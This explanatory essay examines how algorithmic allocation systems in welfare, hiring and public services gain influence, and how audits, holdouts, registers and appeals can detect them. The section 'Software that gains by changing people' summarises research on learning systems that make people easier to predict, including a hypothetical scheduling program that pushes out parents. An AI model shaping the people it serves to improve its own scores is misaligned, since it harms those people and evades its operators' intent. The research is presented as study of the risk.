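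The journalist Joe Flood argues in *The Fires* (2010) that the model used to site fire stations relied on the false assumption that engines were always at their stations. In *A Plague on Your Houses* (1998), Deborah and Rodrick Wallace blame the cuts to fire service for letting fires spread, driving people from their homes and worsening disease.

It is harder to establish whether the models caused the closures. The city was close to bankruptcy in 1975 and would have looked for cuts even without them. Flood also describes officials passing over stations in politically influential neighbourhoods and choosing others further down the list. On that account, the models made partly political choices look impartial. The models' influence depends on which stations officials would have closed without them, and no one ran that comparison.

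Later figures couldn't reliably show whether a fire station should have closed either. A district that loses much of its housing to fire eventually has fewer buildings left to burn, so the number of alarms falls, and a station that closed years earlier may look as though it was never needed.

### Choosing which benefit claims to check

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing an AI model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims its staff review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for people of working age. The department says staff will make all decisions, while researchers warn that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

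The reviews, called Targeted Case Reviews, check whether people are getting the right amount. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*, a guide from an organisation that trains benefits advisers, explains that a claim may be reviewed because the payment could be too high or too low, or because there may be fraud. Anyone the model selects must go through the review, even if staff find nothing wrong. The model therefore influences who has to answer the questions, though staff may decide every outcome.

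Parliament has had trouble finding out exactly how the department chooses these cases. Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2024) records a minister saying in April 2024 that the department used "advanced analytics" to find claims for several teams, including the one that carries out the reviews. That December, after a change of government, another minister said that "algorithm driven risk scoring" was not used to select cases for review, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024). Both answers could be true, since software can search for suspicious patterns without giving each claimant a risk score.

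In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and said the department doesn't use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". IBTimes UK reported the test four weeks later. The reply is compatible with the test, because a model that selects claims for review doesn't refer them *directly* for investigation, even if a member of staff later does.

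An earlier model flagged risky requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to new claimants. In a letter to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, the DWP said the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. The DWP estimated fraud in advances at between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25. Beyond the Vote (2026), a summary of the letter, notes that the DWP had no formal programme of random checks to measure the figure more precisely. The 7,000 rejections therefore don't show how much fraud the model missed among the requests it scored as safe.

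An automated system for detecting fraud in advances also discriminated against older people, disabled people and people of certain nationalities, according to a statement by the legal charity Public Law Project, *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*. The department told MPs that it would use details from past cases to identify fraud, and admitted that its AI had some bias, according to Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy*. If staff used to check one group more often, that group will have more recorded errors, as district A had more red balls.

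The department can more easily avoid this with the new model because it already reviews a random sample of Universal Credit claims each year to estimate total fraud and error. It could use that sample to test how many errors the model misses, and in which groups. If it relies only on reviews that the model selected, it will learn little about the other claims. If it trains the model only to find overpayments, it will also rarely review people who are paid too little, and their underpayments will stay out of the records.

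## How influence grows as organisations come to depend on a system

A system might begin as a second opinion that officials often ignore and, ten years later, decide nearly every case using the same formula. Such growth comes mostly from changes in the people and organisations around the software, so a record of changes to the code wouldn't show it. A system can also have a lot of influence soon after its launch, as Robodebt did, without gaining more later.

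### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of how much an algorithm's operator could change. Performative power is the largest average change the operator could cause in people's outcomes or behaviour by changing the algorithm:

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ over u in U of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

- U is the set of people the system affects, and |U| is how many there are.
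- F is the set of algorithms the operator could use, and f is one of them.
- z(u) is the current outcome or behaviour of person u, and z_f(u) is what it would be under f.
- dist measures the difference between the two, and E averages it over chance.
- sup selects the largest result that any f in F could produce.

Suppose a shop's operator could replace the current scheduling formula with either of two others. The table shows invented weekly hours for the shop's four workers.

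| Formula | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Worker 4 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | – |
| Favours weekend availability | 24 | 36 | 24 | 16 | 5 |
| Favours high sales | 14 | 30 | 36 | 20 | 8 |

The operator's performative power is 8 hours per worker. Every formula allocates the same 100 hours, so the change wouldn't show up in the payroll total. If contracts guaranteed everyone at least 15 hours, the operator couldn't use the sales formula, and its performative power would fall to 5 hours per worker.

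The measure describes what an operator could do, so a retailer that never changes its formula still has this power. Allocation-based influence, by contrast, is the difference between what happens with the system and what would have happened without it.

Performative power can rise without any change to the software if people lose their alternatives. In Hardt and colleagues' model, people will accept inconvenience and other burdens to satisfy an algorithm, up to the value of what they get from the service. A monopoly can therefore have a lot of power over them, while two firms offering perfect substitutes can have none. A benefits office has no competitor, so a claimant with £400 a month at stake might accept almost £400 worth of form-filling, travel and lost privacy. A shop worker with another job offer would put up with much less.

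The paper is about online platforms, but its method could work elsewhere. The effect of any single change gives a minimum for performative power, so an agency could estimate a minimum by trying a new formula on a random group of cases.

People may also change their behaviour to get a better score. Colombia used a poverty score to decide which households qualified for social programmes. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover, 2011) found that households began to cluster just below the cut-off at about the time local officials received the formula, and attributed this to manipulation by officials. Such changes extend a formula's influence to what people do and report, but they also make the score less accurate, which gives the government a reason to replace it.

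### Reviewers who lose practice

A reviewer who rarely judges cases unaided may get worse at it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of experienced endoscopists in Poland, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. It compared colonoscopies they performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced an AI tool. Scientific American reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% in the three months after.

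Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats this as a signal that needs further research, because other changes could explain a before-and-after difference. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies in the first phase and 27.2% in the last. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last phases.

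Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients while the Norwegians had stopped. But an official who reviews software recommendations every day is more like the Polish doctors. The Norwegian result is also too imprecise to rule out a fall from 28% to about 23% among the experienced doctors, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. Neither study tested people who read case files, which takes a different skill from spotting polyps.

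In a hypothetical example, a reviewer steadily loses skill. The reviewer is at first independently informed in half of all cases, and that share falls by a fifth each year. The system is informed in 90% of cases, and its recommendation prevails when it is informed and the reviewer isn't.

| Years since launch | Reviewer informed | System prevails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% |
| 1 | 40% | 54% |
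| 3 | 26% | 67% |
| 5 | 16% | 75% |

The Polish fall was also about a fifth in relative terms, but it happened once, over a few months, and there is no evidence that such a loss repeats every year. If the example included only one such loss, the system's share would stay at 54%.

### Lost staff and lost records

Managers may also move or cut the staff who used to do the work. In 2006, Indiana hired IBM to run welfare applications through call centres, scanned documents and fixed rules, without AI. The state moved about 1,500 of its employees to a contractor. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) reports that thousands of people were denied food stamps, health cover and other benefits, and that the contract tied the state to the arrangement even though the system didn't work as promised.

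Indiana ended its contract with IBM in 2009, and the two sides sued each other. In 2017 a court ordered IBM to pay the state $78 million. After dismissing IBM, the state kept the contractor that had taken over its staff, had it help run a modified system, and didn't return to the old way of working.

An organisation can also lose its record of how people used to decide. If the water company's engineers stop drawing up their own list when the program arrives, nobody can later count how many of the 200 places the program changed. Asking new engineers for an independent list may not help, because they will have learned about the network from the program's lists. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. Losing the record doesn't necessarily increase the program's influence, but it makes it harder to tell whether the program is worth keeping.

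### How cities buy AI

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees in seven American cities about buying AI. Five of the cities couldn't develop AI themselves. Cities had to sign a contract before they could use a vendor's system, and often didn't renegotiate it. Once harms appeared, several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to. One city struggling to reach its vendor found that the contract allowed only five phone calls for support.

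Cities made many purchases without negotiating. Employees could often buy cheap tools with a city purchasing card, and in one city the IT director could see little of what departments bought this way. Cities also "piggybacked" on another government's contract, often without adding their own terms. Piggybacking saves time, but it can spread one vendor's product, and any weak contract terms, from city to city.

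Three of the cities had set up a separate AI review, which can cover free and low-cost tools too. Employees also described walking away from deals, so cities have some control. The sample leans towards large cities, and smaller ones may have less expertise.

Once a buyer has signed a contract, it may have few ways to fix a fault in the system. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, examined software that predicts which students will drop out, so that advisers can help them. Vendors generally forbid colleges to change the model, so the researchers tested six ways of making its results fairer without changing it, using 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario. The methods moved errors between groups of students without consistently reducing them. Two methods used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged, and as a result favoured groups that were already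 better off.

The researchers used their own model and simulated the contract's limits, so a real vendor's system might behave differently. But the study shows that the vendor holds the performative power in such an arrangement, because it can change what the model predicts and which facts it uses, while the college can choose only among adjustments to the results.

### One model for many organisations

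If 40 agencies use the same model, the vendor can alter decisions in all of them with one update. Performative power doesn't reflect this scale because it is an average per person. In the scheduling example, performative power would be 8 hours whether the formula covered four workers or 40,000, as long as the pattern of changes was the same.

A shared model can still raise performative power by removing alternatives. Suppose three employers each have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three will reject the applicant is 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they share a model that gives the applicant the same score each time, the chance is 20%.

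In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that sharing a hiring algorithm can also hurt employers, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own recruiters. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool, one after the other. If both use the same ranking, the second firm gets the candidate ranked second. If the second firm made its own assessment, it would often get its own first choice, who might be someone the first firm had underrated.

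Two firms might both use the same hiring algorithm even if this leaves them both worse off. In a made-up example, each firm's hire is worth 10 if both firms rely on recruiters and 9 if both use the algorithm. If only one firm uses it, its hire is worth 11 and the other firm's is worth 8. Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and get 9 instead of 10.

The losses from monoculture may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the total loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The paper leaves other models for future work. Because the limit applies to the total loss, it doesn't rule out serious harm to an applicant whom every employer rejects.

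### The institutional ratchet

In *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, Dedyaev (2026) argues that welfare systems move more easily from helping people towards controlling them than in the other direction, and calls this an institutional ratchet. Agencies can count money saved and violations detected, and politicians can use those figures in the next budget, but crises that didn't happen are much harder to count.

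New York's labour department, for example, has publicly claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion in unemployment benefit fraud. It couldn't document the figure for the State Comptroller's auditors and refused to give them the data they needed to assess it. The auditors had no power to force a change, and the emergency fraud system became permanent.

Dedyaev's main example of how hard and expensive it can be to reverse a system is MiDAS, the Michigan system that wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud. Starting it took one administrative decision. Redden and colleagues date the end of its automated fraud assessments to 2015, about two years after they began. Dedyaev's paper counts nine years and a $20 million settlement to reverse it, but this overstates how hard it was to stop, because much of the time after 2015 went on lawsuits and compensation.

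Three of the six systems in the study, in Los Angeles County, Washington State and Allegheny County, did not drift towards control. Los Angeles County predicts who may become homeless and offers them help, so a false alarm gives someone help they might not have needed. Washington uses predictions to support young people leaving foster care, and its legislature twice strengthened that purpose through ordinary laws. Dedyaev concludes that who bears the consequences of a system's errors matters more than the type of model.

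The child-welfare model in Allegheny County looks more like general resistance to change than a ratchet. Nine years of evaluations, press investigation and federal scrutiny changed none of the features Dedyaev tracked, including the human judgement that helped keep the system from becoming more controlling.

Dedyaev chose the study's cases to illustrate parts of the theory and coded them alone, so they can't show how common drift is. One check on rival explanations also treats MiDAS as a product of the pandemic, although it began in 2013. The study's account of why agencies favour countable savings is more convincing than its claim that reversal almost always requires outside force.

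### Software that gains by changing people

Software can gain influence in these ways without learning how to extend it, but some training methods could teach it to do so. A system that predicts behaviour can improve its results by making better predictions or by making people easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when learning systems make people easier to predict.

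In one test, a program had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so its best guess for each was zero. But if it guessed above 0.5 for one number, the other would vary less in the next round. The program could therefore make a worse guess now to make later predictions easier.

Programs trained in the ordinary way almost never accepted worse results now to make their own future easier. In a second setup, many programs trained in parallel, and copies of the best 20% repeatedly replaced the worst 20%. When the groups were large, the surviving programs often made this trade, because programs that had already made their own future easier got better results and were copied.

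Another experiment simulated a news site. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Selecting the best programs made predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Only programs that were more than 60% accurate caused this extra change.

The effect therefore depended on three conditions:

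1. The system's choices change the people or data it will meet later.
2. Training rewards the system for those later results.
3. The system is capable enough to find the strategy.

The second condition can be met by accident. One method that was supposed to consider only immediate rewards still failed a related test in three of five runs. Its past and present choices tended to match, so it attributed the effects of past choices to present ones.

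A water company probably won't meet the second condition if it refits its model each January on old records and doesn't select versions by later results. But a retailer could meet it without realising. Suppose it tries 20 versions of its scheduling software in 20 shops and scores them on how well they predict absences. Every quarter, it replaces the worst four with copies of the best four. One version gives parents with unreliable childcare so few hours that they leave, and absences then become easier to predict. The retailer copies that version to other shops, although nobody meant to drive parents out.

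Krueger and colleagues tried moving programs between environments during training so that a program wouldn't benefit from changes it had caused. This greatly reduced the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation. All the experiments used toy environments, so they show that the effect is possible but not that any real allocation system has learned it.

### Systems that organisations have withdrawn

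Dependence doesn't always keep growing. Redden and colleagues, at the Data Justice Lab, found 61 cases in which governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned an automated system. In 31 cases the system was already in use, in nine it had reached a pilot or test, and in three it was still in development. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many of them on facial recognition. More than half of the cases involved policing and law, 12 involved welfare and benefits, and five involved child protection.

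The table gives the most common factors behind the decisions. Many cases had more than one.

| Factor | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agency's own doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |

The first row is evidence against a strict version of the ratchet, since agencies often acted partly on their own doubts, some of them before they depended on a system. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tested a predictive policing program for four years, commissioned an outside evaluation and decided not to continue. Los Angeles County dropped a child-welfare score after a pilot because it couldn't see how the model weighed the facts about a family.

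Outside pressure mattered more once a system was in use. Government reviews or legal challenges led to 18 of those 31 cancellations, and 17 involved investigative or critical media coverage. Legal challenges could be effective but slow. Redden and colleagues counted ten, of which eight succeeded, one was still pending, and one ended early because the government had already stopped the system.

Some systems were much harder to reverse than others. Boston used an algorithm to plan fairer school bus times. When parents objected to the disruption, officials dropped the plan and began working with them on new schedules. Families could see at once how the change would affect them, and the city still had its old timetable. Michigan passed a law in 2017 requiring staff to make fraud findings, but the court didn't approve compensation until 2024. A minister announced the end of Robodebt's averaging,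 but repayment and compensation took years.

The study can't show how likely an organisation is to withdraw a system, because nobody knows how many systems were in use. It also relied on cases that had become public, so it will have missed quiet cancellations.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) examined 40 cases in which organisations abandoned an algorithm because of actual or potential harm. Campaigns against the algorithms went through six phases, which the paper calls discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Because discovery comes first, people must notice a harm before they can campaign against its cause, which is difficult for a supplier that never learns it was left off a shortlist.

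## Why watching actions misses allocations and what can detect them

Campaigns against an algorithm begin when somebody notices a harm. Organisations that use AI agents mostly look for harm by monitoring the agents' actions, such as opening files or attempting payments. This is action-level oversight, which means logging, checking or approving the individual steps an AI system takes. It can catch an agent that emails a client's records to the wrong address, but it is much less likely to catch a ranking that puts the wrong people at the bottom, because the system has permission to rank people.

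### How organisations supervise agents

Suppose a council uses an agent to handle applications for home-repair grants. Its permissions let it read applications and draft letters, but not open payroll records. A log lists every file it reads and every program it runs. An official must approve any payment above £5,000. If something goes wrong, staff file an incident report and somebody investigates.

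Public bodies may not do even this much. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner interviewed six German officials at six agencies. Compliance staff got involved when something triggered a review, such as a new project or a new kind of data. Officials generally didn't treat oversight as a continuing job after approval. Some reduced the scope of their projects before compliance staff saw them. All six had taken an AI course that one of the researchers coordinated, so they may not be typical even of German officials.

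Schmitz and colleagues expect agents to overwhelm this arrangement by producing too many events to review. An allocation system can instead produce too few. The water company's program produces one a year, when the January list arrives.

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), Caputo proposes that American agencies keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. An update that in effect amends the rule the system applies would require a new legal process. This would help with a change like the care programme's from w = 0.7 to w = 0.65, which would be recorded. But a formula can also start selecting different people because the budget shrank or the data changed, and then no update triggers a review.

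### What a log leaves out

Say 2,000 people apply for the council's grants and there is money for 300. The agent reads and scores every application, then ranks them. The log shows 2,000 files read and one list produced, all within the agent's permissions, whether the scoring is sound or gives too little weight to damp in flats.

A system can follow its settings and still break the law. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is a largely automated system for suspending or cancelling the unemployment payments of people who don't meet their obligations. An amendment in April 2022 made cancellation discretionary instead of mandatory, but the department didn't update the software. Carney recounts the Commonwealth Ombudsman's finding that the department took ten months to pause the penalties after recognising the problem. A check that compared each cancellation with the system's settings would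 have passed them all. In October 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported that some of the most severe penalties were about to resume.

Individual errors can also be too small for anyone to stop. Services Australia's computers misapplied the law on dividing up earnings when someone earned money over a fortnight that overlapped two benefit fortnights. This caused at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments, many of which built up from small errors over a long time. A rule that sent only large payments to an official would have missed nearly all of these. Carney uses the case to argue against regulating welfare software by tiers of risk, because each calculation would have looked low-risk.

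The people who lose out may have nothing to report. If there are 300 repair grants, the applicant ranked 301st learns, at most, that the money ran out. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them or their rights. It also found that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI, so people who suspect a problem may not know where to report it.

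The log also lacks the most important comparison, which is between the agent's ranking and the one the official who used to do this job would have made. It can show that a flat ranked 640th, but not that the official would have ranked it 200th. Allocation-based influence is the difference between those two rankings, and recording the agent's steps in more detail won't reveal it.

### How many cases an audit needs

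The obvious alternative is to pull some files and read them. Suppose a national benefits agency approves 52% of applications from one region and 50% from another. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting that difference (the test's power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of cases needed from each region is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

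where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 52% and 50%, n is about 9,800.

| Approval rates | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 90 |
| 60% and 50% | 380 |
| 55% and 50% | 1,560 |
| 52% and 50% | 9,800 |
| 51% and 50% | 39,200 |

An auditor who reads 200 files, 100 from each region, has about a 6% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, barely more than the 5% chance if the regions were treated identically. The files would probably look fine, since a two-point gap can consist entirely of borderline cases that a careful official could have decided either way.

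The gap still matters, because if each region sends in 100,000 applications a year, two points amounts to 2,000 people. A gap of that size would almost certainly show up in the agency's own database, and counting every decision takes far less work than reading 19,600 files. A smaller agency with 1,000 applications a year from each region would need nearly ten years of data, and by then it would probably have replaced the software.

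Small samples can reveal large errors. If 30% of Robodebt's notices had been wrong, checking 200 at random, or 1% of the 20,000 sent each week, would have put the error rate between roughly 24% and 36%. But the auditor would have had to ask employers what they paid in each fortnight, because repeating the department's calculation would not have revealed the errors.

Auditors who make many comparisons also find some differences that aren't real. Twenty independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. It is better to choose the important comparisons in advance and to check any surprising result on new cases.

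### Outcome audits

An outcome audit compares the pattern of results across many cases with a stated baseline. For example, in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Hadi Elzayn and colleagues found that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS doesn't record race, so no official could have seen this disparity in any taxpayer's file. The researchers estimated race from names and addresses.

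They also had an unusually good baseline, because the IRS audits some returns at random to learn how much tax people underpay. These audits showed that differences in underpayment didn't explain the gap. Much of the gap came from the choice of objective. Picking returns to recover the most unpaid tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers, but focusing on wrongly claimed tax credits tended to raise them. The IRS later acknowledged the disparity and said it would cut back the type of audit most responsible.

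Audits can cover refusals as well as payments. Under the main American food assistance programme, states must re-examine random samples of their decisions, including denials. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) cites the result for 2023, when states handled nearly half of denials improperly or without adequate notice. Because inadequate notice counts as a failure, the figure doesn't mean that nearly half of the people denied were eligible. It does provide a fairly low baseline that any automated replacement should have to beat.

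Ho and colleagues argue that American law already requires this kind of testing. Courts judge a procedure's fairness partly by its risk of wrongly depriving someone of a benefit, and an agency that has never measured its error rate can't know that risk. They add that lawsuits by a few plaintiffs aren't enough to control a system that makes mass decisions. This seems right, but an audit compares results only with the baseline its designers choose, so the hospital model that predicted cost would have passed an audit of its cost predictions.

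### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to deal with these problems before adopting a model. Its Smart Check system scored welfare applications to decide which ones investigators should examine. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun describe the system in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025). The city chose a type of predictive model whose workings people can inspect. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and past benefit claims, and left out nationality, gender and age.

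Tests on past cases showed that the model still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. The developers gave some training cases more weight, which largely removed the difference. Amsterdam then tried the model on real applications in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was not clearly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city abandoned it that November.

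The developers had consulted experts, published details and corrected a known bias, but none of this let them predict what happened with live applications. Amsterdam found out because it measured the results and was prepared to stop.

However, a pilot can miss small gaps between groups. With 1,600 applications split evenly between two groups and rates near 50%, it could reliably detect a gap of about seven percentage points, but not a gap of two points. Ending the pilot left the choice with caseworkers, so a fair comparison would need the same figures for their decisions.

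### Holdouts and lotteries

An audit of existing records can show that two groups fared differently, but usually not what the system changed. To measure that, an organisation can keep a holdout, a random share of cases that it decides by another method. If an agency handles 100,000 cases a year, a holdout of about 5,200 can detect a two-point difference in approval rates between the software and the caseworkers it replaced, with the same statistical power as before.

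The places need to be split as well as the cases. If software chooses from 95% of the applicants for a housing scheme and officials choose from the other 5%, the software should fill 95% of the homes and the officials 5%, or they will compete for the same ones. If an optimiser assigns a whole roster at once, the company has to exclude entire shops or wards from it. The trial at Gap in effect did this by leaving nine stores with their existing practices.

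Random tax audits also work as a holdout, since the IRS selects those returns without using its risk scores. They are unpopular because honest people have to spend time proving their honesty. Any holdout also gives some people the worse method, although the organisation may not know which method is worse until it has compared them.

Lotteries are easier to justify when the score can't reliably separate the candidates. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots between proposals near its funding line when its reviewers can't tell them apart. In 2008 Oregon had too few places in its public health insurance programme, so it drew names from a waiting list of about 90,000 people. The draw let researchers compare winners with losers, and they found that insurance led to more use of health care, less financial strain and less depression, but no clear improvement in blood pressure over about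 two years.

A lottery measures the value of getting the resource, which can't be learned from a ranking alone. It works less well for rare events. If the water company drew lots for its last 50 places among 100 similar pipes, and each pipe had a 3% chance of bursting in a year, the company could expect only one or two bursts a year among the 50 pipes not chosen. A lottery near the cut-off would also miss a pipe that the program had wrongly ranked 900th.

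### Published rules and public registers

Outsiders can find faults without waiting for years of results if they have the rules and can run them on test cases. Anyone with Robodebt's averaging formula and the casual worker's payslips could have shown the error in a few minutes.

Publishing an allocation system's code is less useful when the criteria behind its inputs stay private. In 2018 the French government released the source code for Parcoursup, its national system for university places. The code shows how the system matches students to courses, but the matching starts from rankings that each university draws up using its own criteria, and many of those criteria stayed private. A student who wanted to know why they were rejected would have needed the criteria much more than the code. In 2020 France's Constitutional Council ruled that universities must disclose their criteria after each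 admissions round.

Publishing an algorithm can also help people game it, and the contractors who read the Veterans Affairs code could have used it that way. Australia's Attorney-General's Department (2026) says publication may raise concerns about intellectual property, national security and fraud. Carney rejects such exceptions to publication for welfare systems. He argues that if no company will sell the government software on open terms, the government should build its own, even if that costs more. His position is convincing for rules that determine entitlement, which people have a right to know anyway, but less so for models used to detect organised fraud, where an independent inspector with full access might be enough.

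Registers have a more modest aim, to tell the public that a system exists. A record under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard describes what a tool does, how it fits into a decision, what data it uses and how people can appeal. The template also has a field for the process the tool replaced, which preserves part of the baseline. But a description of the old process doesn't show whom it selected, and the standard doesn't require departments to report each year who gained and lost.

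Coverage has been poor. In March 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* that departments had published only 33 records by that January. A private member's bill, UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*, would have required impact assessments and transparency standards. It had reached the House of Commons by September 2025 but had not become law.

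Australia's general duties to publish haven't worked much better. OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, a January 2026 report by the country's information regulator, looked at the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Four disclosed, in the information they must publish, that they did so, nine mentioned automation without saying whether they used it, and ten didn't mention it. None had published guidelines or policies on automation. Some of the other 19 may not automate anything, since legal authority doesn't prove use, but a member of the public couldn't tell.

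### Appeals

An appeal can correct a wrong decision for the person who brings it, but appeals expose a faulty system only if enough people appeal and somebody notices what their cases have in common. Carney calculates that only about one in 2,000 robodebts reached independent review by the tribunal. With 794,000 debts, that is roughly 400 cases.

Some allocations can't be appealed at all. Australia's Job Seeker Classification Instrument, a decades-old statistical model, sorts unemployed people into streams of employment services. One stream leaves people largely to help themselves online, while another funds intensive support. According to Carney, the choice of stream isn't a final enough decision for the tribunal to review, and the government publishes no data on the model's accuracy. In May 2026 the government announced it would replace the model.

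The new Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the one that heard Robodebt cases, can refer systemic problems to department heads and to an advisory council. One person's appeal could therefore lead to a correction for everyone, although Carney calls the power promising but untested. The tribunal may also be busier than its designers expected. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. AI could help people who would otherwise never have written an appeal, but a longer queue delays all appeals.

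### Separating the objective from the operation

Another safeguard is to stop the people who run a system from also choosing what it maximises. British monetary policy works this way. The government sets the inflation target, the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it, and the Bank's governor must write a public letter if inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point. A council could do the same by voting on the weights for its repair grants and leaving the housing department to run the software. This would prevent the department from quietly changing the weights and councillors from moving a particular applicant up the list.

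Separating policy from payments can fail, as Robodebt shows. Australia already had one department for welfare policy and another, Human Services, for payments. Carney cites an analysis by Jacob Priergaard, who considers this split one of the scheme's causes. Human Services had to find budget savings but couldn't change who was entitled to what, so it could save only through cheaper service and tougher compliance. In effect, it had its own objective, which no one had adopted as welfare policy. Separation also needs a measure that outsiders can check, as they can with inflation. A department that calculates its own savings can report success even when the debts it claims from welfare recipients are wrong.

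### What became of the Robodebt recommendations

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made two recommendations on automation, which the Ombudsman later applied to aged care. Recommendation 17.1 concerns a consistent legal framework with explanations, review and published rules. Recommendation 17.2 concerns a body to audit automated decisions and their outcomes.

In November 2023, the government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, some only in principle, and committed to a legal framework for automated decisions, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). But both recommendations on automation were only to "consider" reform, so the government could accept them without promising a law or a new regulator. A year later, the Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) listed both as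 "Ongoing".

Officials consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025. Carney complains that their consultation paper neglected monitoring and enforcement and never mentioned designing systems with the people who would use them. In May 2026 the Attorney-General's Department said it was still developing the framework. In July the government chose the Attorney-General to lead it, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

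Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill on 7 September to make such a framework mandatory, and describes it on her page *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks parliament, summarises the bill as requiring risk assessments, explanations and a power to override high-risk systems. The bill would also create a public register and let the Ombudsman audit systems. It is still before parliament, and private members' bills rarely pass without the government's support.

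From 10 December 2026, agencies' privacy policies must include information about decisions that software makes solely or substantially, if those decisions affect people's rights or interests. The duty concerns personal information, so it wouldn't obviously cover a list of pipes. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for officials who commission new laws, states that software needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision and that automation can produce many inaccurate decisions in a short period. A ranking that an official then approves may not need that authority, because formally the official makes the decision.

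The government has moved faster on the commission's other reforms, including the new tribunal. But more than three years after the report, Australia has no general framework in force for automation and no body with the dedicated auditing role the commission described.

### Carney's argument about prevention

In a 2026 article, Carney asks whether the reforms would stop another scheme like Robodebt, and suggests imagining a lawful one that uses either a bad formula or a sophisticated learned model that promises attractive savings. Robodebt ended because courts could find it unlawful. Carney doubts that either lawful scheme would have ended under the old system without a change of government.

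Carney thinks that, in principle, the greatest benefits come from catching a bad system before launch, by consulting the people it will affect and running a pilot. But he argues that governments won't do this properly for the schemes that need it most. They keep a measure expected to save billions secret until they announce it in the budget, so nobody outside can help design it. By then ministers have promised the savings, and consultation becomes a way to get approval for a decision already made. He thinks public hearings before an independent body would probably be enough protection, but that cost, delay and politics have kept them from being a serious option.

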